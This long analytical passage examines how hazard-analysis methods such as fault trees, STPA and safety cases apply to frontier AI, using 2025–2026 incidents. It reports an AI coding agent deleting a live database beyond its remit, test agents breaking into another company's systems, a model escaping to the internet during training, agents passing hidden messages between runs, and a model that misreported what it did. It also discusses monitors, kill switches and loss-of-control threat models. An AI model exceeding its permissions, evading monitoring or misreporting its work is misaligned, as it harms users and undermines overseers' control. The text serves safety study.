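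Other developers had made similar changes. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has said that its measures do much less good if the rest of the industry does not adopt them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in mid-2026 on a review organised by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. They gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, among the nine companies they assessed.

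The institute has campaigned for years for much stronger action on AI, and it chose reviewers who largely share its concerns, as Axios pointed out. The grades reflect the reviewers' judgement. The changes to the pause commitments are easier to verify because the companies publish their frameworks and explain the revisions.

The companies' argument has some merit. A developer that paused alone would lose customers and staff, and the pause might prevent very little harm if a competitor released an equally dangerous model a month later. But the same argument applies to any expensive safeguard, including the repairs that developers might need to make after a hazard analysis. It therefore also supports rules that bind every developer at once, as the safety-case regulations bound every offshore operator in British waters.

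Anthropic's new policy weakened its promise to pause but added regular reports on the risks of its models and a public plan for improving its safeguards. A developer could therefore do and publish more hazard analysis while leaving itself freer to proceed despite the hazards it finds. NASA likewise proceeded despite a known hazard in 1983, when it approved the waiver for the shuttle's booster joint.

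## 2025 and 2026: what trials of the methods on frontier AI found, and the obstacles

By mid-2026 frontier developers had published little structured hazard analysis, so most of the evidence on whether the methods suit frontier AI comes from outside researchers, who usually had to work from public documents or invented cases. What each method can contribute is shown by a fairly ordinary failure in which a coding agent deletes a company's customer database.

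### A deleted database

In a fault tree, the permanent loss of the database is the top event. Three things must happen together, so they sit under an AND gate: the agent issues a destructive command, a reviewer fails to stop it, and the company can't recover the data from a backup. Suppose the agent issues such a command in 1 of 10,000 tasks, review misses 1 in 100 of them, and recovery fails 1 time in 50. If these are independent, the expected number of losses over a million tasks is

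1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.02.

Now suppose the reviewer is a language model similar to the agent and tends to accept the same mistaken reasoning. It misses half of the destructive commands, and the expected number of losses becomes

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/50 = 1.

The risk is 50 times as high, although the agent makes errors no more often than before. The reviewer might still catch 99 per cent of the errors in a general test, but the tree should use the rate at which the reviewer misses this particular agent's errors, which could be much higher than 1 per cent.

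PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had a similar incident on 24 April 2026. Its coding agent, Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and recent backups in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, its cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, gives more of the founder's account. The agent had run into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which it guessed belonged only to a test system. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

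Landymore reports in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* that the agent had found an access token, a kind of digital key, with much broader powers than anyone at the company realised. Landymore also cautions that the founder relied heavily on the agent's own account of events. PocketOS first used a three-month-old backup, and Railway later restored the data. This was an accident as defined here, because customers temporarily lost bookings, but nothing in these reports suggests damage near the $10 million threshold for a severe one.

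With no review and no separate recent backup, the last two probabilities in the tree become 1. If the agent still issued a destructive command in 1 of 10,000 tasks, the company would expect 100 losses in a million tasks. A separate backup that failed 1 time in 50 would cut the expected losses to 2, even if the agent did not improve.

The fault tree includes the backup only as a number, whereas an FMEA requires someone to ask how the backup and the token could each fail.

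| Part | Failure mode | Local effect | System effect | Severity | Detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Works on live systems as well as test systems | Agent can delete live data | Database lost if the agent chooses the wrong target | Critical | List everything the token permits | Issue a token that works only on test systems |
| Backup | Shares a volume with the live database | One command deletes both | None until someone deletes the volume | Critical | Practise a recovery after a simulated deletion | Keep a copy that the agent's token cannot reach |

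The second row also shows an error in the tree. If one command deletes both the database and the backup, that is a common-cause failure, and the figure of 1 in 50 for recovery was wrong.

In STPA, the unsafe control action is the agent ordering the deletion of a volume that holds live customer data. The team then asks why a working agent might do this. It might infer that the volume holds only test data, because neither the volume's name nor the provider's response shows otherwise. The token is valid, and the provider's software correctly carries out the command. A narrow FMEA could miss this because nothing has broken. The team might therefore require the provider's software to show what a volume contains and wait for a person to approve its deletion.

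STPA also covers the approval step. Someone who receives 200 requests a day may stop reading them, and a request that includes the agent's confident explanation may be especially easy to approve.

### Three methods applied to a generic developer

A frontier developer's organisation is much harder to analyse than one database. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied a generic developer whose coding agents work on its own software. They asked how people there could lose the ability to restrict, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assumed the developer already had common safeguards, such as human code review and restricted access.

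Their first method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), looks for gaps in a description of how an organisation is supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues compiled the description from developers' published policies and reports, and from the law. They found about 50 places where it was incomplete or inconsistent. For four important actions, the public record named no person or team responsible:

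- keeping the rules on access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risks and preparing quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the use of a model;
- reporting incidents.

The public record described several controls that enforce rules, such as limits on which commands an agent can run, but not who writes those rules. It also identified someone who could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but no one with the same power to reduce it.

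These are gaps in what developers have published. Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that nobody inside the companies is responsible for these jobs, but outsiders cannot check whether anyone is, even though the risk assessments and quarterly summaries correspond to legal duties. It can be dangerous when nobody is responsible for a job, as when nobody passed on the warnings before the Three Mile Island accident.

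The team's STPA then examined how the safety staff, the software engineers and the agent control the company's code. One unsafe control action was an order to stop an agent, given too late to prevent harm. This could happen even if the staff recognised the danger immediately, because the company's approval procedure might take too long.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even when no one and nothing fails. For example, a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may end up checking that the two agree, instead of judging the code independently. As agents write more of the company's software and tests, the company may also start judging new work by standards that earlier agents helped to set.

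FRAM is meant for work that analysts can observe, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, so they could not tell whether either problem was occurring. They point out that tests of a model alone would not have produced their findings, but this is weak evidence for the methods because such tests don't examine who runs the company. A careful auditor reading the same policies might have noticed the missing owners without using STECA. The trial shows that the methods can produce specific questions for a frontier developer, but not that they work better than an ordinary audit.

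Carlucci and colleagues had decided against using fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP. They argued that fault trees and FMEA focus on failures of individual parts, that HAZOP needs a clearly defined process, and that a gradual loss of control may have no single triggering event. These are good reasons not to rely on the older methods for gradual loss of control. But the database example has a clear top event, and a fault tree quickly shows how much a separate backup reduces the risk.

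### A table of ways to lose control

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) tried to make STPA easier to apply to AI. They started with a simple arrangement in which a person controls a process that contains an AI system. They went through each part of this arrangement, including the person's commands and the feedback to the person, and listed ways the AI could make control fail.

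In one entry, the AI has different goals from the ones its designers intended, and it obeys an order to stop only when stopping does not interfere with its own goals. In another, a company has no adequate safety limits to apply because AI has developed faster than regulation. An analyst can use the table for prompts, much as a HAZOP team uses guide words. Reading it in the other direction, from a property of AI to its possible effects, could help someone writing rules for many systems.

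The demonstration case was a national intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The table covers only systems already in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, AI systems that control other systems, and models that improve themselves or change their own training, all of which frontier developers are working on. Barrett and colleagues did not compare their table with other methods and do not claim that it is the best or that it finds every hazard.

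### Adapting probabilistic risk assessment

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to carry PRA over from reactors to AI. The assessor starts with aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access through tools. The assessor then traces how each aspect could lead to harm in society, and works backwards from possible harms to their causes. For each pathway, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

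The written assumptions may be more useful than the total. A reader who sees that a low estimate depends on an agent having no internet access can check whether that is still true. But the report card could mislead people, as the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary did.

Other researchers have had more success with a narrower problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes nine quantitative models of how criminals might use AI in cyberattacks. The researchers divided each attack into steps and estimated how likely it was to succeed without AI. They then used test scores and other evidence to estimate how much AI would help. Carlucci and colleagues explain this is possible because security specialists have decades of data on attacks and a standard list of the steps attackers take, neither of which exists for a loss of control over AI.

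### Missing failure rates and specifications

A reactor analyst can combine the failure rates of pumps, valves and switches. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that nobody can divide a neural network into parts in this way, and that an AI system may fail in ways that were not in the original diagram. Incident reports don't provide the missing rates because they rarely record how much people used the system, as Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Landymore lists earlier accidents involving AI tools at Amazon, Meta and a software startup, but ten such accidents in a million tasks would be a far higher failure rate than ten in 10 billion.

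Developers could start by recording the number of tasks or tool calls alongside the number of failures. Even a clean record then provides some evidence. If an agent completes *n* independent, comparable tasks without issuing a destructive command, there is 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is below about

3/*n*.

Completing 30,000 tasks without a failure would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Supporting a limit of 1 in a billion would take 3 billion tasks without a failure, so testing alone cannot rule out a rare catastrophe.

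Where there are too few records, Wisakanto and colleagues would use their broad bands. If each of the three probabilities in the database tree could lie anywhere within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere within a thousandfold range. That range is too wide to show that a system meets a strict limit, but the estimate can still help in choosing between two designs. For example, a separate backup that works 49 times out of 50 cuts the risk by the same proportion whether the agent makes mistakes often or rarely. STPA avoids the problem because it doesn't need failure rates.

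An analyst of a chemical plant also knows what each pipe is supposed to do, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose model should do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that the breadth of these models' functions makes both HAZOP and FMEA harder to apply.

The best reply is to analyse one use at a time. Pan and colleagues suggest giving an agent an operating procedure like one for a junior employee. It would list which tools and targets the agent may use, what it must never do, and when it must stop or ask for help. The company would enforce the procedure through permissions that the agent cannot change. STPA needs even less of a specification at the start. A company doesn't have to describe everything a good coding agent would do before deciding that it must not lose its customers' records.

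This moves some of the work from the developer to its customers. A developer can't analyse every customer's network, and a small company like PocketOS may not have anyone who can do the analysis.

### Unexpected capabilities and shared weaknesses

A developer may also discover after release that a model can do more than its tests showed. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, tests may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than it will have in use. A hazard rating that depends on the model's limitations, like OpenAI's "improbable" rating for Codex building a weapon, can then become wrong without anyone noticing.

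Carlucci and colleagues deal with this by treating a mismatch between safeguards and capabilities as a hazard. The developer must keep its safeguards strong enough for the model's actual capabilities, detect when they fall behind, and then either strengthen them or restrict the model. Detection is the weak point, because the developer may be relying on the same tests that missed the capability. Safeguards designed for a capable agent are more reliable. For example, a token that doesn't work on the live database protects the database from a clumsy agent and from most skilled ones, but not from an agent that can break the access controls.

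The database example assumed that a similar AI reviewer would share the agent's mistakes. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual failure rates gave the wrong figure for how often they would all fail. For example, if two AI reviewers each miss half of all destructive commands, together they miss a quarter when their failures are independent, but they miss half, the same as one reviewer alone, when both miss the same commands.

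In some of the experiments Pan and colleagues describe, agents exceeded their authority more often when they passed work down longer chains of agents, even though they completed more of the tasks.

To keep safeguards from failing together, a company can use ones that work in different ways, such as a permission limit, a human reviewer and a backup the agent cannot reach. Using another AI company's model as a reviewer may also help, but two models trained on much of the same text could still make the same mistakes. The company should therefore measure how often its safeguards fail on the same case. This is difficult because many AI safeguards are new and have little record in real use.

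An accident would do little to remove these technical obstacles. A deleted database gives a developer one vivid example, but not a failure rate or an explanation of how the model works. An accident is more likely to remove organisational and commercial obstacles, because managers can hire people, delay a release or share records once they have a strong enough reason.

### Different analysts, frequent releases and few experts

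Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that another team using their sources would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which at least leave a written record of each judgement that others can challenge. The earlier experiment with two hospital teams suggests that the differences between teams can be large.

Using two teams makes a longer list and gives a rough idea of what both have missed. Suppose each team finds 50 hazards and 15 are on both lists. The second team has found 15 of the first team's 50, or 30 per cent. If it finds hazards in general at the same rate, its own 50 are also 30 per cent of the total, which is therefore about

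50 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 167.

The combined list has 85 hazards, so about half are still missing. Both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, so the true total is probably higher than estimated. The calculation doesn't identify the missing hazards, but it can keep a company from assuming that a long list is complete.

Frequent releases are another obstacle. A developer may change a model or its tools every few weeks, and Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about the old version may no longer hold. They recommend recording each change and retesting whatever it affects. Much of the hazard analysis can still apply. In the database example, a new model would change how often the agent issues a destructive command, and perhaps how often an AI reviewer notices, but not where the backup is or what the token permits. However, the developer would have to restart its count of clean tasks, so one that releases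 models quickly may never collect enough evidence to show that a rare failure is rare.

Few people know both hazard analysis and frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that only a handful of well-funded organisations can carry out rigorous outside evaluations. Companies can train more people, but at Google this has taken time, and many engineers don't use STPA after a class. A company can start with the few systems that could do the most damage and use a language model for some of the work.

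### Language models as hazard analysts

STPA is repetitive, which makes it tempting to automate. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe the method's cost, more than doubt about its value, as the main limit on its use. Their tool, published in July 2026, has a language model list the losses, hazards and controllers. The software then creates a blank entry for every combination of a command and one of STPA's four types of unsafe action. The model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip one. But if the model leaves out a controller at the start, the software creates no entries for that controller.

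The tool also adds risks. A language model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". It may leave no record of how it reached a result, and someone who tampers with the system description could steer the analysis. Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to the tool and derived 29 rules. Some cover the content of an analysis, such as a ban on invented facts. Others cover how the tool runs. For example, it must record which model produced each result, and it must not distribute a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer gives a written reason for an exception.

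They then had language models analyse the tool and checked whether the rules reappeared. A stronger pair of models produced all 8 rules on running the tool and 18 of 21 on content, while a weaker pair produced 3 and 12. In a separate test on 20 difficult prompts, giving a model the content rules raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no clear difference. They also reported that another early result, which seemed to show a jump to full coverage of the rules, disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

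These results don't show whether a tool would find the hazard that later causes an accident. A program checked for the rules by searching the models' text for particular wording, so a model could pass by mentioning a rule without applying it well. Models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but a longer list isn't necessarily better.

The most serious risk arises when a language model analyses an agent built on a similar model. If both treat deleting a test volume as harmless to live data, the same error that leads the agent to cause the loss will leave the hazard out of the analysis. People should therefore draw the control structure and choose the losses themselves, and use the model mainly to suggest entries they might have missed. Carlucci and colleagues took a somewhat similar approach, using language models to suggest loss scenarios and help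 identify other patterns, and treating the results as possibilities to consider, not a complete list.

### Secrecy and competitive cost

A useful hazard analysis describes a system's weaknesses, so a developer has good reason not to publish all of it. For example, an attacker could use a list of which agents have exceptions to the normal restrictions. Carlucci and colleagues propose publishing summary figures and giving the full records to an auditor, such as a government AI safety institute, under a duty of confidentiality.

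The auditor would still need enough access to check what the developer says. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that tests based only on a model's answers tend to miss risks. Deeper access could expose trade secrets or make theft easier, although secure facilities can reduce that danger. The auditor also needs independence. A developer that chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and can block publication can hide bad results even if the auditor sees every record. Public funding, rotating auditors and a legal right to publish serious findings would help.

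Competition affects how much risk a developer will accept as well as how much it will spend. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a growing practice of judging a new model by how much risk it adds compared with a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. Suppose each company accepts a model that is 10 per cent riskier than the last one on the market. After ten releases, the risk is

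1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times the original, although no single release looked much worse than its rivals. A fixed limit on total risk would prevent this, but someone has to set it for every company.

The cost argument is weaker for the simplest repairs, because moving a backup or narrowing a token's permissions costs far less than delaying a model. Customers also have reasons to ask for these repairs. PocketOS contacted lawyers after losing its database, according to Live Science. A cloud provider or coding-agent maker that expects lawsuits, or whose customers fear similar losses, could adopt hazard analysis without waiting for a catastrophe. A company captures less of the benefit when most of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers.

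### Safety cases without safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that the safety cases AI researchers began proposing in 2024 borrowed the name and much of the prestige of an established engineering practice but left out most of its discipline. All three work at a centre for safe AI at the University of York that specialises in this kind of safety work, so they have a professional stake in the older approach.

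Feakins, Habli and Morgan's main complaint is that, under the AI proposals, developers would start the safety case too late. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when they begin developing a system and keep it up to date until they retire it. The AI proposals are mostly about whether a finished model is safe to release. The critics compare this with aviation, where tests are only one part of the case for an aircraft engine. The engine is safe mainly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. A developer that waits until a model is finished to start the safety case can no longer change the model's training data or choose a different design.

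They also criticise the reasoning in some of the proposals. The 2024 template on cyberattacks supports one claim, that a system poses no risk of a new kind of attack, with evidence but no argument for why that evidence is enough. A low score on a hacking test, for example, supports such a claim only if the test covers the relevant attacks and the model tried to do well. Without a hazard analysis and such an argument, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision the company has already made.

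Feakins and colleagues suggest that developers keep a hazard log, a running list of hazards, the measures against them and who is responsible for each. They also want industry standards for particular hazards, like those car makers use. In one of their examples, a developer cannot remove all information about dangerous weapons from a model's training data, so it trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds another safeguard because that training is imperfect. It then records the remaining risk and names the person who accepts it. Feakins and colleagues have not tried this on a real model, and they expect many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as uncertain as frontier AI.

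Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a different objection, which Feakins and colleagues summarise as the view that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is largely the gathering of evidence about risk throughout development. That answers the objection that safety cases are empty paperwork, but a company that has to argue for its own product still has a reason to favour the evidence that supports it. An independent reviewer who can reject the case, as in the British offshore industry, would do more to correct this than a better template.

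Feakins and colleagues are persuasive about what the AI proposals left out, but the comparison with aircraft engines also shows a difference between the fields. An engine designer can often explain why a thicker part will not crack, while an AI developer may only be able to report that a change in training made a bad behaviour rarer in tests. Developers rely on testing partly because they don't understand their models well enough to rely on design, and better knowledge of safety engineering would not by itself solve that.

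### Systems that nobody fully understands

Some critics conclude that no method of this kind can be enough. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It argues that nobody can build a superintelligent system safely, however rigorous their engineering, because AI systems are "grown rather than crafted" and humanity will have only one chance to get such a system right.

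The website contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, decided to quit if the probability was higher than three in a million. The scientists could calculate the danger because they understood the physics. NASA, which understands its rockets in detail, limits the chance that a launch will kill its crew to 1 in 270. Nobody understands the inside of a large AI model that well. The website also says that developers are not even mildly cautious, which seems inconsistent with their safety testing and delayed releases, but its argument about understanding doesn't depend on that claim.

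Barrett and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that engineers already use STPA on systems that contain people, whose minds nobody fully understands either, and that a chief executive can control an organisation that knows far more than any one person. They acknowledge that AI systems may differ from people in their speed and in how widely they could deceive. The second reply is that trying to draw a control structure may show that no effective control exists, which would be a good reason not to build the system. This works only if the analysts recognise the problem, because an arrow labelled "shut down" looks the same on a diagram whether or not the AI would obey.

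The methods suit today's agents best where something outside the model can prevent the loss. For example, a developer can keep a backup out of a coding agent's reach without understanding the agent's reasoning. But if an AI can defeat access controls and deceive its reviewers, every probability in the fault tree depends on the AI's behaviour, and the safeguards could all fail together. FRAM has a similar limit, because it assumes that nobody in the system is deliberately working against the controls. For a system that could get around every outside safeguard, the methods can show how much depends on the model behaving well, but not whether it will do so.

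## July to December 2026: what developers changed after their agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI said its models had reached limited private data, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents* reports. That makes the break-in an accident rather than a near miss. But public accounts mention no deaths and no damage close to $10 million, so it was not a severe accident by the standard used here.

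OpenAI has published the most detailed account of its response. Some of its measures fix weaknesses the agents exposed. Others require staff to argue, with evidence, that a piece of work is safe enough to go ahead. Very few involve a structured search for hazards that nobody has encountered yet.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's measure | Kind | In motion before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Training pause, stronger isolation, wider monitoring | Repair | Partly, under its 2025 framework |
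| September | Deadlines for disclosing incidents | Incident investigation | Partly, under California's SB 53 |
| 28 September | Guidelines on safety documents for training runs | Safety argument, with a little hazard analysis | As a proposal from researchers |
| 9 November | Control Room, a central way to stop a model | Repair | No public sign of it |
| 18 November | Safety cases in use, with a review at each stage | Safety argument | As a proposal from researchers |
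| 30 November | Proposed capability thresholds for all developers | Safety argument | Partly, since companies already had their own |

### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach "Critical", the top level for cyberattacks in the company's framework.

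OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level while it is still in development. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to tighten its controls on Astra even if its agents had never broken into Hugging Face. The break-in better explains why the new rules also required closer monitoring of less capable models whenever they used tools during training or testing.

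OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly, narrowed network access and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also began inspecting its models' internal activity at every token (fragment of text) they produced, and automated investigators looked into anything suspicious. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes and expected them to pause the work if they could not show within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring increased the computing needed to run the models it covered by about 20 per cent.

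A real incident tested these arrangements on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and there was confusion about whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

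In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was a stop command that came too late. Carlucci and colleagues identified the same one when they applied STPA to a generic AI developer. OpenAI's August repairs had made it much better at detecting problems but had not ensured that detection would lead to a stop. An STPA of the new arrangements would have made someone ask what would happen if the stop command were late or missing, though it might still have overlooked the particular fault.

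### Control Room

OpenAI repaired the fault with Control Room, announced on 9 November. Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Every research job gets an identification number. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. If somebody cancels that permission, the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the system refuses all requests.

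This design doesn't rely on each researcher's program to respond to a stop command. OpenAI's researchers change those programs constantly and could easily remove a safeguard inside them by mistake.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring program orders a stop. If the reviewer in September had ordered one immediately, Control Room could have ended the run within about 19 minutes of the breach, but it would not have helped the reviewer decide whether to stop the run. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or figures on how often staff have used it and how many stops were false alarms.

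OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the records of the July break-in. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the monitors work, because the engineers knew what had happened. The September escape is better evidence, since nobody had planned it.

The largest change was to the training environment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier models should train without live internet access, and that the company has cut whole computing clusters off from the internet. The Department of Defense's ranking of remedies places design changes above added devices. An agent with no outside connection cannot break into another company, however capable it is. But a configuration error defeated one of these barriers in September, so OpenAI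 has its strongest models attack them continuously.

The Department of Defense would class Control Room as a safety device and the monitors mainly as warning devices. OpenAI's response was substantial, judged by whether it changed anything real. But its engineers learned where to make most of these changes from what the agents did, not from a hazard analysis.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning on frontier models. Before such a training run, a company would have to produce structured documents arguing that it was safe, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers would review the argument, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be accountable for the argument and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in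 time, the run would pause automatically, as should have happened on 20 September.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star we are building towards", as The Indian Express reports, and acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The guidelines also covered practical matters, such as cleaning up training data and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions. They did not cover what happens once staff or customers start using a model.

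*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested safety cases for developing models as well as deploying them. Starting the case before training is finished partly answers Feakins, Habli and Morgan's complaint that developers would start too late. But by the time reinforcement learning begins, a developer has usually chosen the model's design and finished pretraining, the long first stage of training.

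In the guidelines, OpenAI recommended one practice that comes close to hazard analysis, the "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and explain why. This can bring out doubts that staff would otherwise keep to themselves. But a pre-mortem relies on what the participants think of. It does not take them through the system part by part, as HAZOP does with its guide words, or command by command, as STPA does.

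OpenAI moved from aspiration to requirement six weeks after the guidelines. When it announced Control Room, it said every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. On 18 November it said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before release.

After Piper Alpha, by comparison, British regulators did not finish accepting safety cases for all offshore installations until 1995, seven years after the disaster. OpenAI had a simpler task, because it answered only to itself and could start with a limited kind of work. But an "approved safety case" can be anything from a short form to a detailed argument with evidence for every claim. If researchers need one for each of a very large number of jobs, most will probably be short. OpenAI's own managers approve them, with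 possible oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, so nobody outside the organisation can reject a weak one. Safety cases that are short and approved only internally can become the "paper safety" that Feakins and colleagues warn about.

### No named method of hazard analysis

The names FMEA, fault-tree analysis, HAZOP and STPA do not appear in OpenAI's November account of its layers of protection, in its later proposal for shared thresholds, or in press summaries of its September guidelines or of what Anthropic did and proposed. There is therefore no public evidence that a frontier developer adopted any of the four by name in the five months after the break-in, although one may have used them privately.

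OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, but a single cause could defeat more than one of them. For example, an AI reviewer might share the mistakes of the model it checks. The company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient. Without a systematic search for common causes, however, that evaluation covers only the combinations of failures its staff have thought of.

OpenAI also based decisions on ordinary testing. On the day it published the guidelines, news broke that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its main model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision shows that a bad evaluation result can stop the release of a nearly finished product without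 any formal hazard analysis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business.

In September OpenAI also set up a process that lets any employee report an incident. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. The incidents in its first six reports included a model looking for other people's exposed access keys and agents passing messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate. These reports begin a record of near misses, which the AI field had lacked.

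### Outside judgements of OpenAI's changes

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, reviewed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thought they would put OpenAI "miles ahead of where we are today" if it carried them out in full, but he did not think the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He was also uneasy about how much the guidelines rely on listing risks one by one. Harold Lewis's group had a similar worry about fault trees for reactors in 1978.

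Mowshowitz suggested counting an incident whenever a model tries to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard prevents it. A company that counts only successful escapes ignores its near misses, so it will have very little to learn from when escapes are rare.

Mowshowitz also quotes a harsher criticism from Sean Heelan, a security researcher. Heelan thinks OpenAI assumes that its training must continue and that it will try to keep incidents to a minimum. He argues that OpenAI should instead have to guarantee that it won't interfere with other businesses, and train only if it can keep that promise. Mowshowitz partly disagrees. He would accept some interference if OpenAI could and did pay for the damage, but he thinks the case is different if the damage could be catastrophic.

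The disagreement is about how much risk to allow, which a hazard analysis cannot settle. The rules for British offshore operators also permit some risk, but an operator has to persuade a regulator that the risk is acceptable, while OpenAI decides that for itself.

### The proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI partly recognised this problem. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed that all leading developers agree on a series of capability thresholds. Before passing each one, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. For the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that it could monitor its models reliably. OpenAI complained that it was making expensive safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards.

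OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns a probability *P* to a passage of *N* tokens, its perplexity is

*P*^(−1/*N*).

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is hard to compare between companies because it depends on how each company's software splits text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the same passage a probability of 1 in 4,096. The perplexity is 4 if the passage is split into six tokens (4⁶ = 4,096) and 8 if it is split into four (8⁴ = 4,096), even though the models predicted the passage equally well. Developers could correct for this by using the same text and calculating perplexity per character, but they would have to agree to do so.

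InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that comparing companies is difficult and that perplexity misses improvements that come from a model reasoning in steps. Citing TechCrunch, InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures. OpenAI also did not say who would enforce the thresholds or what part governments would play.

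A demonstration that safeguards are sufficient is a kind of safety argument, so the proposal would extend OpenAI's own approach to its competitors. But thresholds based on perplexity, like earlier capability tiers, would not account for the environment the model runs in.

### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

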